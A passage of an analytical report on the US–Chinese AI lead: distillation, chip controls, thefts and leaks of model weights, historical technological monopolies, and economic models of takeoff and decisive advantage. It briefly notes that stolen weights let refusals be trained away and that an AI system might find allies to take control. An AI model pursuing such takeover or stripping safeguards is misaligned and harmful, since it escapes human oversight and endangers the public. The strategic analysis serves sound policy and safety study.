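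A fall of that size may slow distillers less than it suggests. Anthropic can count only the collection it detects, so a campaign it missed would also look like a reduction. Even if the count is right, 10% of Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges would be 15 million, and 1% would be 1.5 million, still almost twice what DeepSeek used to train its small reasoning models. Distillers can also switch to other companies' models. Moonshot has begun to distil models from Google and Meta instead, according to an unnamed person quoted in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters story in The Business Times.

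The chip rule took effect on 19 November. Chinese companies had been renting advanced Nvidia chips in other countries, which earlier controls on shipments did not prevent. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a data centre anywhere in the world now needs an American licence to give a company based in China access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips. At 40% of their theoretical speed, 750 H100s would need about four months to repeat DeepSeek's 2024 training run for R1's base model. The rule therefore allows enough computing power without a licence for experiments and small models, but hardly enough for a flagship model of 2027.

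Within a week, the Business Times carried a report that Zhipu had missed its November date for GLM-5.5, and that Moonshot expected the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all overseas computing. In that case, Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K4, might come around the middle of 2027 instead of January. Both claims come from unnamed people.

The new rule can't explain much of Zhipu's delay. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that data centres already serving Chinese customers may continue until 17 February 2027 while they apply for a licence. Some companies did react early. Nvidia reportedly told manufacturers to stop shipping servers to four South-East Asian countries, and Moonshot reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia. But GLM-5.5 was already due when the rule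 took effect. One unnamed source blames defences against distillation for part of the delay. The model's size is another plausible cause, since large training runs often overrun and GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as its predecessor.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests a way to tell the effects of the two restrictions apart. He expects the defences against distillation to hurt sooner, by weakening the updates that companies release between flagship models, and the loss of chips to hurt later, by delaying the flagships. Zhipu's experience in the autumn doesn't fit this pattern very well, because its update, GLM-5.4, came out in November and the flagship was late. Having fewer of Claude's answers to train on may still have weakened the update, but no one knows how good it would have been with more.

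Comparing companies is not much easier. Moonshot and Alibaba have the two largest totals in Anthropic's figures, and according to the consultant Paul Triolo, they also rely more on overseas data centres than their Chinese rivals do. If both fall behind, the cause could be restrictions on either distillation or overseas computing. DeepSeek would make a better test, because it allegedly used Claude heavily but has been preparing to train on Huawei's chips. If it slowed down as much as Moonshot, that would point to the restrictions on distillation, although moving to new chips can also delay a developer. Tom's Hardware notes reports that DeepSeek is already struggling with American companies' efforts to hide their models' reasoning.

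The gap between American and Chinese models is an even worse measure, because it also depends on the leader's progress. The wider gap reported in November followed the release of Claude Fable 5.2, which would have widened the gap even if Chinese developers had kept all their chips and data.

The restrictions may also fail to produce the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic hopes for. Its policy paper cites an estimate that stricter controls would leave America with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. If effective compute grows 30-fold a year, as in the rough calculation for followers with less compute, an 11-fold advantage amounts to a lead of eight and a half months. A 12-month lead would require a 30-fold advantage, and a 24-month lead a 900-fold advantage. Keeping methods secret would have to supply the remaining months, so a lead of 12 to 24 months would depend on stopping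 distillation and theft as well as restricting chips.

### Known thefts and leaks

In the best-documented theft of AI secrets, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied thousands of pages of confidential files to a personal account from May 2022 until the spring of 2023. The files described the design of Google's AI chips and the software that lets thousands of chips work together to train a model, but the theft did not involve a model itself. While still employed at Google, Ding negotiated for a senior post at one Chinese start-up and founded another. Prosecutors charged him in March 2024 with four counts of stealing trade secrets, and later expanded the case to seven counts of that offence and seven of economic espionage. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him on all 14.

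Economic espionage requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, so the verdict does not mean that China ordered it. Neither start-up has appeared among the leading Chinese developers, which suggests that files about a rival's data centres are of limited use without the chips and engineers to build similar ones. Google did not discover the copying until late 2023, about a year and a half after it began.

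In July 2024 the *New York Times* reported that a hacker had entered an internal OpenAI discussion forum in early 2023 and taken details about the company's technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told employees about the breach but not the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no links to a foreign government.

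Model weights have also leaked, though not those of frontier models. In early March 2023 somebody posted download links for Meta's first LLaMA models on the forum 4chan, about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. OpenAI released the far stronger GPT-4 less than two weeks later. In January 2024 a model by the French company Mistral appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive said a customer's employee had leaked an old version. In both cases people with legitimate access seem to have passed the weights on, and everyone could see the leaks because the leakers published the weights.

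There is no well-documented public case of a state stealing the weights of a frontier model. Even the September accusations, the most serious so far, concern answers that Chinese companies collected through customer accounts.

### How well companies protect their weights

The standard study of this risk is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. They identify 38 ways in which an attacker could obtain a model's weights, from bribing employees to breaking into the hardware, and sort attackers into five categories by their resources:

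| Category | Typical effort | Typical budget |
|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | One person for several days | $1,000 |
| Opportunistic professionals | One expert for several weeks | $10,000 |
| Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experts for several months | $1 million |
| Ordinary operations by leading states | 100 experts for a year | $10 million |
| Top-priority operations by the strongest states | 1,000 experts for several years | $1 billion |

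For each category of attacker, RAND's 2024 report "Securing AI Model Weights" describes a level of security that would probably stop it. According to the report, no company could yet reach the highest level, and doing so would take years of work and help from national security agencies. Aschenbrenner's fear that China would steal the weights is therefore reasonable if China treats the theft as a top priority.

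Companies have since strengthened their defences. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced a stricter security standard alongside Claude Opus 4, though it did not claim the standard would stop the most capable states. One measure limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. This works well because the files are so large. A model the size of Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter. Copying it out would take about six hours at a gigabit per second, but 26 days at a hundredth of that speed, which would give defenders much more time to notice.

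Attackers have also become more capable. RAND categorises them by their people and money, and AI can now do some of those people's work. Anthropic's September report describes individual hackers running campaigns against several victims at once, on a scale that would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. It is uncertain whether this applies to well-defended targets too. If it does, a criminal group could now do some of what RAND expected only states to do. A defence that met one of RAND's levels in 2024 may no longer stop the attackers it was meant to stop.

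American law on model weights has loosened. A January 2025 rule put the weights of advanced closed models under export control, but the government never enforced it, and the November 2026 rule on rented chips removed that control, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). This makes little difference to theft, which is still a crime.

### What stolen weights would give

A thief who took the weights of the leader's best model would immediately have the same model. If it was unreleased, the thief would have a better model than any public one, including those of the leader's American rivals. The thief would also get abilities that are hard to distil. Kimi K3's weakness in cybersecurity may come from Claude's refusal to answer cybersecurity questions, but someone who has the weights can train the refusals away.

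The leader would still have its chips, its staff and its next model. The example of a follower 9 points behind shows how quickly the lead would return. The leader gains 1.5 points a month, the follower gains 0.3 from its own research, and diffusion closes about 13% of the gap each month. If theft cuts the gap to zero and everything else stays the same, the gap after t months is

gap = 9 × (1 − e^(−0.133t))

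The gap grows back to 3 points after three months, 5 after six and more than 7 after a year. To stay level, the thief would have to steal again whenever the leader produced a better model. Between 2024 and mid-2026, a better model appeared at the frontier about every seven weeks. A spy with lasting access could perhaps keep up, but one break-in would not be enough.

This calculation assumes that the stolen model doesn't help the follower do research. If the model tripled the follower's own research speed, from 0.3 to 0.9 points a month, the gap would never exceed 4.5 points. But the leader would have the same model and more chips to run it on, so its research should speed up as well. With a tenth of the leader's chips, the follower could run only about a tenth as many AI researchers.

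Stealing a better training technique improves every later model the thief trains, until the technique is obsolete or everyone knows it. The thief still has to train those models, but over several years the technique could be worth more than one set of weights. It is also far easier to steal, since it may fit in a few pages or in an employee's memory.

### Thefts nobody hears about

The known cases are a badly skewed sample. Ding's theft became known because Google found his copies, and the LLaMA and Mistral leaks became known because the leakers published the files. A competent intelligence service would avoid both mistakes, and a company that discovered a theft might keep quiet about it, as OpenAI did. If one in five successful thefts became public, three thefts would all stay secret about half the time. The absence of a documented case is therefore weak evidence that no state has stolen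 frontier weights.

Chinese models give some indirect evidence about whether American models' weights have been stolen. A company that had received a leading American model's weights should have a model about as good at everything, unless it was hiding that it had them. Kimi K3's average score on the benchmark of 41 security tasks was less than half that of the leading American models, so it doesn't look like a copy of one of them. But a government that stole a model might give it only to its own hackers, and then no public benchmark would reveal the theft.

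The measured lag of about seven months already includes the effect of any secret thefts that helped Chinese developers. If such thefts did help, the lag would grow if American companies became much better at protecting their secrets, even if Chinese researchers worked as well as before, though nobody outside the intelligence services can say by how much.

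## What earlier technological leads brought their holders

Followers in AI have mostly stayed within months of the leader. A short lead could still matter if its holder can quickly turn it into lasting power, and earlier technologies offer a way to check whether leaders can do that. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons is the most useful case because it has exact dates and the rival was hostile. It lasted a little over four years, from the first test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949.

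### A monopoly with very few bombs

For most of that time the United States had hardly any bombs. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* gives the official figures. The count in *Table of US Nuclear Warheads*, from the environmental group NRDC, is higher but shows the same pattern.

| Year | Official count | NRDC count |
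|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 |
| 1951 | 438 | 640 |

US military planners thought they would need about 400 bombs to defeat the Soviet Union, according to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002). By either count, the stockpile did not pass 400 until 1951, two years after the US monopoly ended. The armed forces also lacked enough trained teams to assemble the few bombs they had.

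Delivering the bombs would also have been difficult. Weapons and Warfare's *B-29 and B-36* notes that the B-29 bomber and its variant, the B-50, were too slow to escape jet interceptors and could not reach Soviet targets from the continental United States. An attack would therefore have depended on bases abroad.

In May 1949 a committee of American officers estimated the effects of an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities over about 30 days (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*). Assuming that every planned bomb would reach its target, the committee expected up to 2.7 million deaths and a loss of 30 to 40% of Soviet industrial capacity. But it did not expect the Soviet government to surrender, and it thought the bombing would make most of the population more willing to fight. The Soviet army could still have advanced rapidly into Western Europe, although fuel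 shortages would have weakened it later. The committee still wanted the bomb used early in any war, because nothing else could do so much damage so quickly.

The monopoly brought little political advantage either. The historian David Holloway says in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that Stalin wanted his own bomb as soon as possible, and meanwhile wanted to show that he could not be intimidated. Stalin didn't expect an American attack, since the United States was demobilising and its people were tired of war. So he was willing to raise tensions, as in the Berlin blockade of 1948–49, while avoiding war. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nitze's "Bludgeon"* lists the blockade among the shocks of Truman's presidency, along with Soviet domination of Eastern Europe and Mao Zedong's victory in China.

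Fear of the atomic bomb may have made Stalin more careful. But the Soviet Union had just lost 26 or 27 million people in the Second World War, so he already had good reason to avoid another war.

### What espionage saved

The Soviet Union had at least four spies at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. Historians identified the fourth, Oscar Seborer, only in 2019, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019). An important theft can evidently stay secret for 70 years.

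The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviets their most valuable information, including a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb was essentially a copy. Spies may have saved the Soviet project about two years, according to estimates cited by the Federation of American Scientists. MiGFlug's *The Spy Who Gave Stalin the Bomb*, a weaker source, gives one to two years.

If those estimates are right, the monopoly would have lasted until between August 1950 and August 1951 without espionage. By then the United States had roughly 250 to 400 bombs on the official count. Espionage may therefore have ended the monopoly just as the stockpile was approaching the size planners wanted.

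Soviet intelligence on the atomic bomb was of limited use while the country's leaders lacked the will to act on it. In October 1941 a spy passed Moscow a British report concluding that a bomb was feasible. The leaders did nothing with it, because German troops were approaching Moscow and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. According to the Carnegie Corporation of New York's (1995) summary of Holloway's book, they still felt no urgency in 1945, though they knew a great deal about the American project. Stalin ordered a crash programme two weeks after Hiroshima.

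The programme then needed uranium, reactors and an enormous workforce. In early 1945 perhaps 1,000 people were working on the Soviet bomb, and by 1951 there were over 600,000, many of them miners. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director, had promised a bomb by 1947, but problems with plutonium production helped delay it by two years. He also said that finding 100 tons of uranium oxide in a German town had saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. That may be about half as much time as all the spying saved.

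Someone who stole an AI model's weights would avoid most of these delays, but the leader could also deploy its model much faster than the United States could build bombs. A commenter on Paul Christiano's online essay *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* rejects the nuclear analogy because copying software takes almost no time.

### Too short, or never used

Christiano thinks the United States probably had a decisive advantage but did not press it. In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* he guesses that a four-year lead in nuclear weapons is enough for such an advantage, but a two-year lead is not. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted to use the lead while it lasted, through a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, which he expected to become a nuclear power and then fight the United States.

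In *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, two researchers who study AI and nuclear strategy also favour the explanation that the United States held back, and attribute its restraint to ethical, political and normative constraints.

The small stockpile is a serious problem for the view that only restraint kept the United States from conquest. The Harmon committee expected even a perfect attack to leave the Soviet government in power and its army able to move west. The United States might still have won a long war, because its factories were out of reach and it was building bombs ever faster. But it would probably have lost much of Western Europe first, and then had to occupy a vast and hostile country.

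The United States might have achieved a more limited aim, such as stopping the Soviet bomb programme. Christiano thinks it could have, but others replied that the programme was spread over secret sites that American bombers could not have found. The United States never tried, so this part of the disagreement is hard to settle. Its four-year lead was probably too short for conquest, but the Soviet Union may have got its bomb because the United States chose not to act.

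American leaders also didn't know how little time they had. One group of experts estimated in 1946 that the Soviet Union would need five years to build a bomb, according to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*. In 1948 the physicist Arthur Compton thought 1952 was the earliest date and said he would not be surprised if it took until 1970. The CIA's most probable date was mid-1953. If the CIA had been right, the monopoly would have lasted until the United States had about 1,000 bombs. A leader that overestimates its lead has less reason to act early, and may lose the lead before deciding how to use it.

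Unlike the United States in 1945, today's leader would also face a rival that already has nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that deterrence limits how far even a technologically superior state can impose its will. The years of the US nuclear monopoly therefore don't support Aschenbrenner's expectation that superintelligence would overcome nuclear deterrents.

### Kokotajlo's argument and his mistake

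Daniel Kokotajlo's argument of 2019 draws on a longer stretch of history. He starts from Christiano's prediction that AI will resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster, and tries to show that one project could still gain a decisive strategic advantage. Kokotajlo reasons as follows:

1. Since the Industrial Revolution, a lead of 30 years would have been enough for a great power to take over the world.
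2. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 3 years to 0.3 years should be enough.
3. Technology projects often have leads of that size.
4. A project could keep such a lead for several years by hoarding its discoveries, because leaks and spying will not speed up as much as research does.

For the first step, he borrows the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point advantage means winning about 90% of the time. He thinks the Germany of 1939 would have had roughly that advantage over the entire world of 1910. He also points to the warships of 1850, which iron-hulled steamships had made obsolete by 1860. For the fourth step, he notes that the Soviet Union took four years to build a bomb despite its spies. He gave at least a 30% chance that some project would get the opportunity to take over.

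The comparison with 1910 leaves out the supplies an army depends on. One critic objected that 1939 tanks would have run out of fuel in 1910 because the oil industry could not have supplied them.

Christiano objected to the fourth step. He expects AI progress to depend mainly on computing power, energy, data and other software, which a project has to buy. A project that sells its technology can use the income to buy more of them, and it can trade for other projects' private discoveries. A project that hoards its technology can do neither, so it should fall behind. Kokotajlo answered that investors or governments could support a hoarder for a few years. DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, was then losing about a billion dollars a year.

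Christiano accepted that a major power could pull ahead and win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress sped up. He doubted that a company could do the same, so the disagreement was partly about who would hold the lead.

A few months later Kokotajlo found an error that he thinks none of his critics had noticed. He explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If the leader has 90 secret ideas and the follower gains 30 ideas a year, the leader is three years ahead. If everyone's research becomes ten times faster, the follower gains 300 ideas a year, and the same 90 ideas give the leader a lead of less than four months.

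The speed-up therefore shortens both the lead the leader has and the lead it needs. Suppose the leader starts three years ahead and the speed-up is s. It needs a lead of 30/s years, but if both sides get nearly all their ideas from public research, its actual lead falls to about 3/s years, a tenth of what it needs whatever the value of s. At s = 10, it needs three years and has less than four months. At s = 100, it needs less than four months and has 11 days.

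The result is different if every project keeps all its ideas secret. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. A lead of three years would then remain three years, and at s = 10 it would be enough. In the analogy, progress that everyone shares is like a wind that pushes both cars equally. The result depends on how much of the leader's progress comes from its own secret research.

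Kokotajlo now says that his original argument was wrong and that correcting it leads to nearly the opposite conclusion. He still believes the second and third steps, and he thinks a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough. The 30% is a guess rather than a result of the model.

### What Cortés needed besides steel

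Kokotajlo's best example of a small force defeating a large one is Hernán Cortés, who landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and captured the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, in 1521. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* quotes a report that likens a country with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors.

The Spaniards had steel weapons and armour, guns, horses and ocean-going ships, which the Aztecs lacked, but this equipment was not enough to defeat them. In June 1520 the Aztecs drove Cortés out of their capital and killed hundreds of his men. When he returned, he had reinforcements from the Spanish Caribbean and 13 small warships, which his men used to cut off the island city. Above all, he had tens of thousands of warriors from Tlaxcala and other peoples who wanted to be rid of Aztec rule. Smallpox had meanwhile killed a large part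 of the population, including the emperor Cuitláhuac.

The Spanish conquest of Mexico weakens the claim that a project must outproduce the world before it can take over. Cortés had a tiny fraction of Mexico's wealth and won largely by exploiting its divisions. An AI developer, or an AI system, might also find allies inside the society it wanted to control. But Spain's technological lead was far longer than a few months, and the Aztecs had only two years to adapt. The Mapuche of southern Chile, who had more time, learned to fight on horseback and kept most of their territory out of Spanish hands for more than two centuries.

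### Invention and diffusion

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that national power has depended less on which country invents a technology than on which country spreads it most widely through its economy. He focuses on general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which can improve almost every industry. He contrasts his view with the theory that a country rises by dominating the newest industries and collecting the profits before others catch up.

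One of Ding's cases is the period from about 1870 to 1914. Germany dominated the new chemical industry and made most of the world's synthetic dyes, so under the rival theory it should have pulled ahead. But the United States became the leading economic power. He attributes this to machine tools and interchangeable parts, which American manufacturers adopted in one industry after another, from sewing machines to bicycles. British inventors had developed many of the early machine tools, but the United States had the advantage of a large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers and shared standards that let methods pass from one factory to the next.

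The United States also had a growing population and abundant land, coal and iron, so it is hard to know how much machine tools contributed to its rise. Ding studies only three industrial revolutions, which provide few cases for separating these causes.

If he is right about AI, a lead of seven months in models should matter little for economic power. If a technology takes 40 years to spread through an economy, a follower that gets it seven months late still has it for more than 98% of that time. Economic power would depend on how well each country uses the technology, and the leading inventor has no obvious advantage in that. The United States ranks only 24th in AI adoption, at 28%, against 61% in Singapore, according to Stanford figures reported by The Cipher Brief (2026), a national-security publication.

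New technologies spread slowly in the past partly because people had to learn new skills and redesign their factories. AI systems that could do much of this work themselves might spread faster. But they would probably spread faster in the follower's economy too, once the follower had them.

### How slowly armed forces absorb technology

Armed forces face similar delays. In *Engines of Power* (2023), Ding and Allan Dafoe argue that electricity changed warfare broadly, but only after a long delay, and that countries with a strong electrical industry benefited most. Even for the atomic bomb, a single weapon with an obvious use, it took six years to get from the first test to a stockpile of 400.

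For AI, The Cipher Brief puts the time needed at "not months but years", though it offers no data. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, says there that most military AI projects get stuck between a prototype and a system that soldiers trust. They need clean data, secure computers, clear lines of authority and connections to older equipment not designed for AI. The Pentagon could use OpenAI's models only through the cloud, which an enemy could try to cut off in a war.

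The article concludes that a lead of a few months has almost no military value, but this doesn't quite follow. If both sides take three years to put a new model to use, the side that had it seven months earlier still fields it seven months earlier. The lead disappears only if the follower absorbs the technology faster, which could easily happen because seven months is small in a process that takes years. Estes himself says that a three-month gap can vanish if the other side is better at using AI in operations.

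War also shortens the delay. Ukraine has put AI into drones while fighting and adapted them as conditions changed. Cyberattacks may need even less preparation, since an AI system can carry them out from a data centre without new vehicles or retrained soldiers. Slow absorption is therefore a better argument against a quick conventional victory than against Aschenbrenner's scenario of disabling an opponent's forces by hacking.

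### No earlier technology did its own research

All these cases are evidence about whether a lead becomes power. They are much weaker evidence about whether an AI lead would grow, because people did the research in every case. Having the first fission bomb did not make American physicists think faster. The United States led the Soviet Union by four years in fission bombs and by three in two-stage hydrogen bombs, which the United States first tested in November 1952 and the Soviet Union in November 1955.

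Some earlier technologies helped to improve themselves. Engineers used machine tools to make more precise ones, and they have long used computers to design better computers. But people still had to find each improvement, and a rival could train or hire people too. If AI systems replaced most of those people, a leader's rate of discovery would depend on the quality of its own models and the number of copies it could run, and neither the atomic bomb nor machine tools are a precedent for that.

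## Models of when a lead grows and when it shrinks

Economists have turned to mathematical models because there is no precedent for a technology that does its own research. These models can show what would have to be true for an AI lead to grow and which unknown quantities matter most, but they can't show that a lead will grow.

### Why a follower six months behind may need a year

The simplest case is a leader that stops. In Gan's model, the gap G then shrinks each month by the follower's own research, a, and by the share δ that diffusion closes:

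dG/dt = −(a + δG)

Solving this for the moment when the gap reaches zero gives the earlier formula for the catch-up time:

T* = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG/a

Here G is the gap when the leader halts, and u is the follower's progress from diffusion at that moment divided by its progress from its own research. If the follower had been keeping pace, it was gaining a + δG a month and was therefore G/(a + δG) months behind. Dividing the catch-up time by this lag leaves an expression that depends only on u:

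T* / lag = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

The ratio is 1 for a follower that copies nothing, and it rises with u. At u = 3.9, where diffusion supplies 80% of the follower's progress, the ratio is 2. A six-month lag then takes twelve months to close, because the follower soon has little left to copy.

The lag and the catch-up time are scenario assumptions, and the share of progress due to diffusion is the value that makes them consistent. That share is very sensitive to the lag. With constant speeds and a catch-up time of twelve months, it is 94% for a lag of four months but 58% for a lag of eight, the two ends of the range the AI Futures Project proposed. The numbers are therefore most useful for showing how the quantities depend on one another.

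### How far behind a follower settles

If the leader keeps moving at a steady speed v, the gap drifts towards a resting level of (v − a)/δ. A wider gap gives the follower more to copy and speeds it up, and a narrower one slows it down. The follower overtakes only if the leader moves more slowly than the follower's own research. Dividing the resting gap by v turns it into a lag in months:

lag = (1 − a/v) / δ

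This formula shows how faster research would affect a lead. If leader and follower both speed up threefold, a/v stays the same, so the lag does too, but the gap in capability triples. If only the leader speeds up, the lag grows, but it can't exceed 1/δ, which is about nine and a half months with Gan's δ of 10.6% a month. As long as diffusion continues at the same rate, it limits how many months behind a follower can settle but not how much worse the follower's AI can be.

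The formula also shows that the record since 2023 is weak evidence about diffusion. The best Chinese models have trailed by roughly 8 ECI points while the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year, or 1.17 a month. A steady gap of 8 points requires only that a + 8δ equals 1.17, so it fits equally well with no diffusion and with Gan's δ. Without diffusion, Chinese developers would gain all 1.17 points from their own research. They would catch up in about seven months if the leader halted, and would lose nothing if American companies became more secretive. With Gan's δ, they would gain 0.85 points a month from diffusion and 0.32 from their own research. They would then need about twelve months to catch a halted leader. If the leader kept its pace and diffusion stopped, the gap would widen from 8 points to 18 within a year.

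### The same six months early and late in a takeoff

Progress accelerates during a takeoff, so a model with steady speeds describes it poorly. Gan's capability index starts at 0, when AI can automate the engineering side of AI research, and reaches 1 when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to get from 0 to 1.

Two assumptions make the path accelerate. Compute doubles every six months, which doubles research capacity only once a year because extra compute has diminishing returns. And with the same compute, AI at level 1 does research ten times as fast as AI at level 0. Together they put the leader's capability after t months at

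F(t) = −log₁₀(1 − 0.492 × (2^(t/12) − 1))

where 0.492 is the number that makes F(18) equal 1. The leader reaches 0.5 only after about 15 months, so it covers the second half of the index in the last three.

If a follower retraces the same path six months later, then at the start it is where the leader was at month −6. Since 2^(−0.5) is 0.707, its capability is −log₁₀(1.144), or −0.058. When the leader finishes, the follower is where the leader was at month 12. Since 2^1 − 1 is 1, its capability is −log₁₀(0.508), or 0.294. The gap has grown from 0.058 to 0.706, though the follower has been six months behind throughout.

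| Month | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | −0.058 | 0.058 |
| 6 | 0.099 | 0.000 | 0.099 |
| 12 | 0.294 | 0.099 | 0.195 |
| 15 | 0.493 | 0.178 | 0.315 |
| 18 | 1.000 | 0.294 | 0.706 |

The points on this index are arbitrary, but they correspond to research speeds. With equal compute, the leader's AI does research 14% faster than the follower's at the start and about five times as fast at the end.

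This is the same effect as in Kokotajlo's example of two cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The follower still reaches level 1 six months after the leader, so the lead matters only if the leader does something irreversible in the meantime. If the leader stopped at level 1, the gap would be wider than half the index from month 17 to month 21, giving the leader four months to disarm a rival or lock in control. A leader that kept improving might have longer, but Gan's index ends at 1, so it doesn't measure how much longer.

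How much a six-month lag matters depends on how long the takeoff lasts. Gan cites AI Futures Project forecasts for the same stretch of progress, with medians from 9 to 18 months and 90th percentiles from 3.6 to 15.5 years. The next table rescales the curve to different lengths and keeps the lag at six months.

| Length of takeoff | Gap at the start | Gap when the leader finishes |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 0.10 | 0.90 |
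| 18 months | 0.06 | 0.71 |
| 36 months | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| 15.5 years | 0.01 | 0.16 |

If the takeoff lasted six months or less, the leader would finish before the follower had begun. If it lasted 15 years, the follower would be close behind almost until the end.

The gap also depends on the shape of the curve. Stretching the curve assumes that compute growth slows in proportion. If compute kept doubling every six months through a 36-month takeoff, as in Gan's slow case, even more of the progress would come at the end, and the final gap would be 0.60 instead of 0.51. If progress did not accelerate, a follower six months behind in an 18-month takeoff would trail by a third of the index throughout.

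### Whether better software can keep speeding up research

Gan assumes the acceleration, part of which comes from new chips. A more extreme possibility is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software faster and faster on existing chips. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* that AI able to do all AI research could cause this.

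The main obstacle is that ideas get harder to find. Researchers can discover each idea only once, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that they have already made some of the easiest gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data. Economists express the balance between the two forces as a number, r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips, doubling software efficiency also doubles the amount of research done each month. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the previous one, so progress accelerates if r is greater than 1 and slows if it is less.

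The same number determines whether a lead grows. Suppose the leader's software takes six months to double for the first time, and a follower with equal chips starts six months later and learns nothing from the leader. At month 6 the leader's software is twice as good as the follower's in every case. By month 18 the cases differ greatly:

| r | Months for the first three doublings | Leader's improvement by month 18 | Follower's improvement | Leader's advantage |
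|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6, 12, 24 | 4-fold | 3-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6 | 8-fold | 4-fold | 2-fold |
| 2 | 6, 4.2, 3 | 68-fold | 5.8-fold | 12-fold |

AI does all the research in each of these cases, but with r at 0.5 the leader's advantage shrinks even though nobody copies anything. Full automation therefore doesn't guarantee a growing lead. With r at 2, the formula would produce infinitely many doublings in less than 21 months. Real software must reach some limit before then, and *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* tries to model how far away that limit is. Once the leader reached that limit, a follower could catch up.

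Eth and Davidson think the evidence on past research suggests r could be above 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) explains why such estimates are uncertain. They come from years in which compute grew rapidly, so some of the progress attributed to research may have depended on extra chips. The transformer design, whose advantage grows with the size of the training run, is one example. On a fixed set of chips, r would probably be lower than in the past. But estimates that count only efficiency gains in training, or only those in running a model, miss part of the progress and understate r. Researchers also disagree about how to measure software quality.

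### The compute objection

AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. A million automated researchers would be of limited use if they had to wait for the same chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) states this objection in terms of σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well extra thinking can replace compute.

Suppose compute is fixed at 1, the amount of thinking, L, starts at 1, and the two have equal weight. If σ is 0.5, research output is 2/(1 + 1/L). Ten times as much thinking raises output 1.8-fold, and no amount of thinking can more than double it. If σ is 2, output is ((1 + √L)/2)², so ten times as much thinking raises it 4.3-fold and a thousand times as much raises it 266-fold.

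In general, a software intelligence explosion looks possible if σ is above 1. If σ is below 1, it requires each discovery to make the next so much easier that even a constant number of human researchers would have set off an explosion. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* calls that condition fairly implausible, so the dispute is largely about whether σ is above 1.

Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have in the past reduced the compute that experiments and training runs need, so the same chips could run more and more of them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* adds that researchers might learn to extrapolate better from small experiments, or turn to approaches that need less compute. It also notes that economists have tested growth models only against rates of a few percent a year, far below those of an intelligence explosion.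 These replies are plausible, but they show only that the bottleneck might be avoidable. If σ is well below 1, a leader could automate all its research and still advance no faster than its supply of chips allowed.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* adds another possible bottleneck. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, and it lets AI take over tasks that only humans could do before. In the long run, the slower of these two effects sets the pace of research. A company whose AI writes code a thousand times faster still has to wait for its staff if they must choose every research direction themselves.

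### Leads that compound through use

Economic feedback could also widen a lead, even without AI that improves itself. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), published by RAND in February, models two economic blocs in which AI can do any job a human can. If the leader's advantages reinforce one another so that the follower can't restore the balance, the leader has a "decisive economic advantage". Sytsma distinguishes this from a decisive strategic advantage, since being far richer doesn't automatically bring military or political control.

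The core of the model is two gaps between the blocs, x in the quality of their AI and z in how widely they use it. After any initial head start has faded, and as long as there are enough chips, they change each year as follows:

change in x = λx × x + β × z

change in z = ρ × x + λz × z

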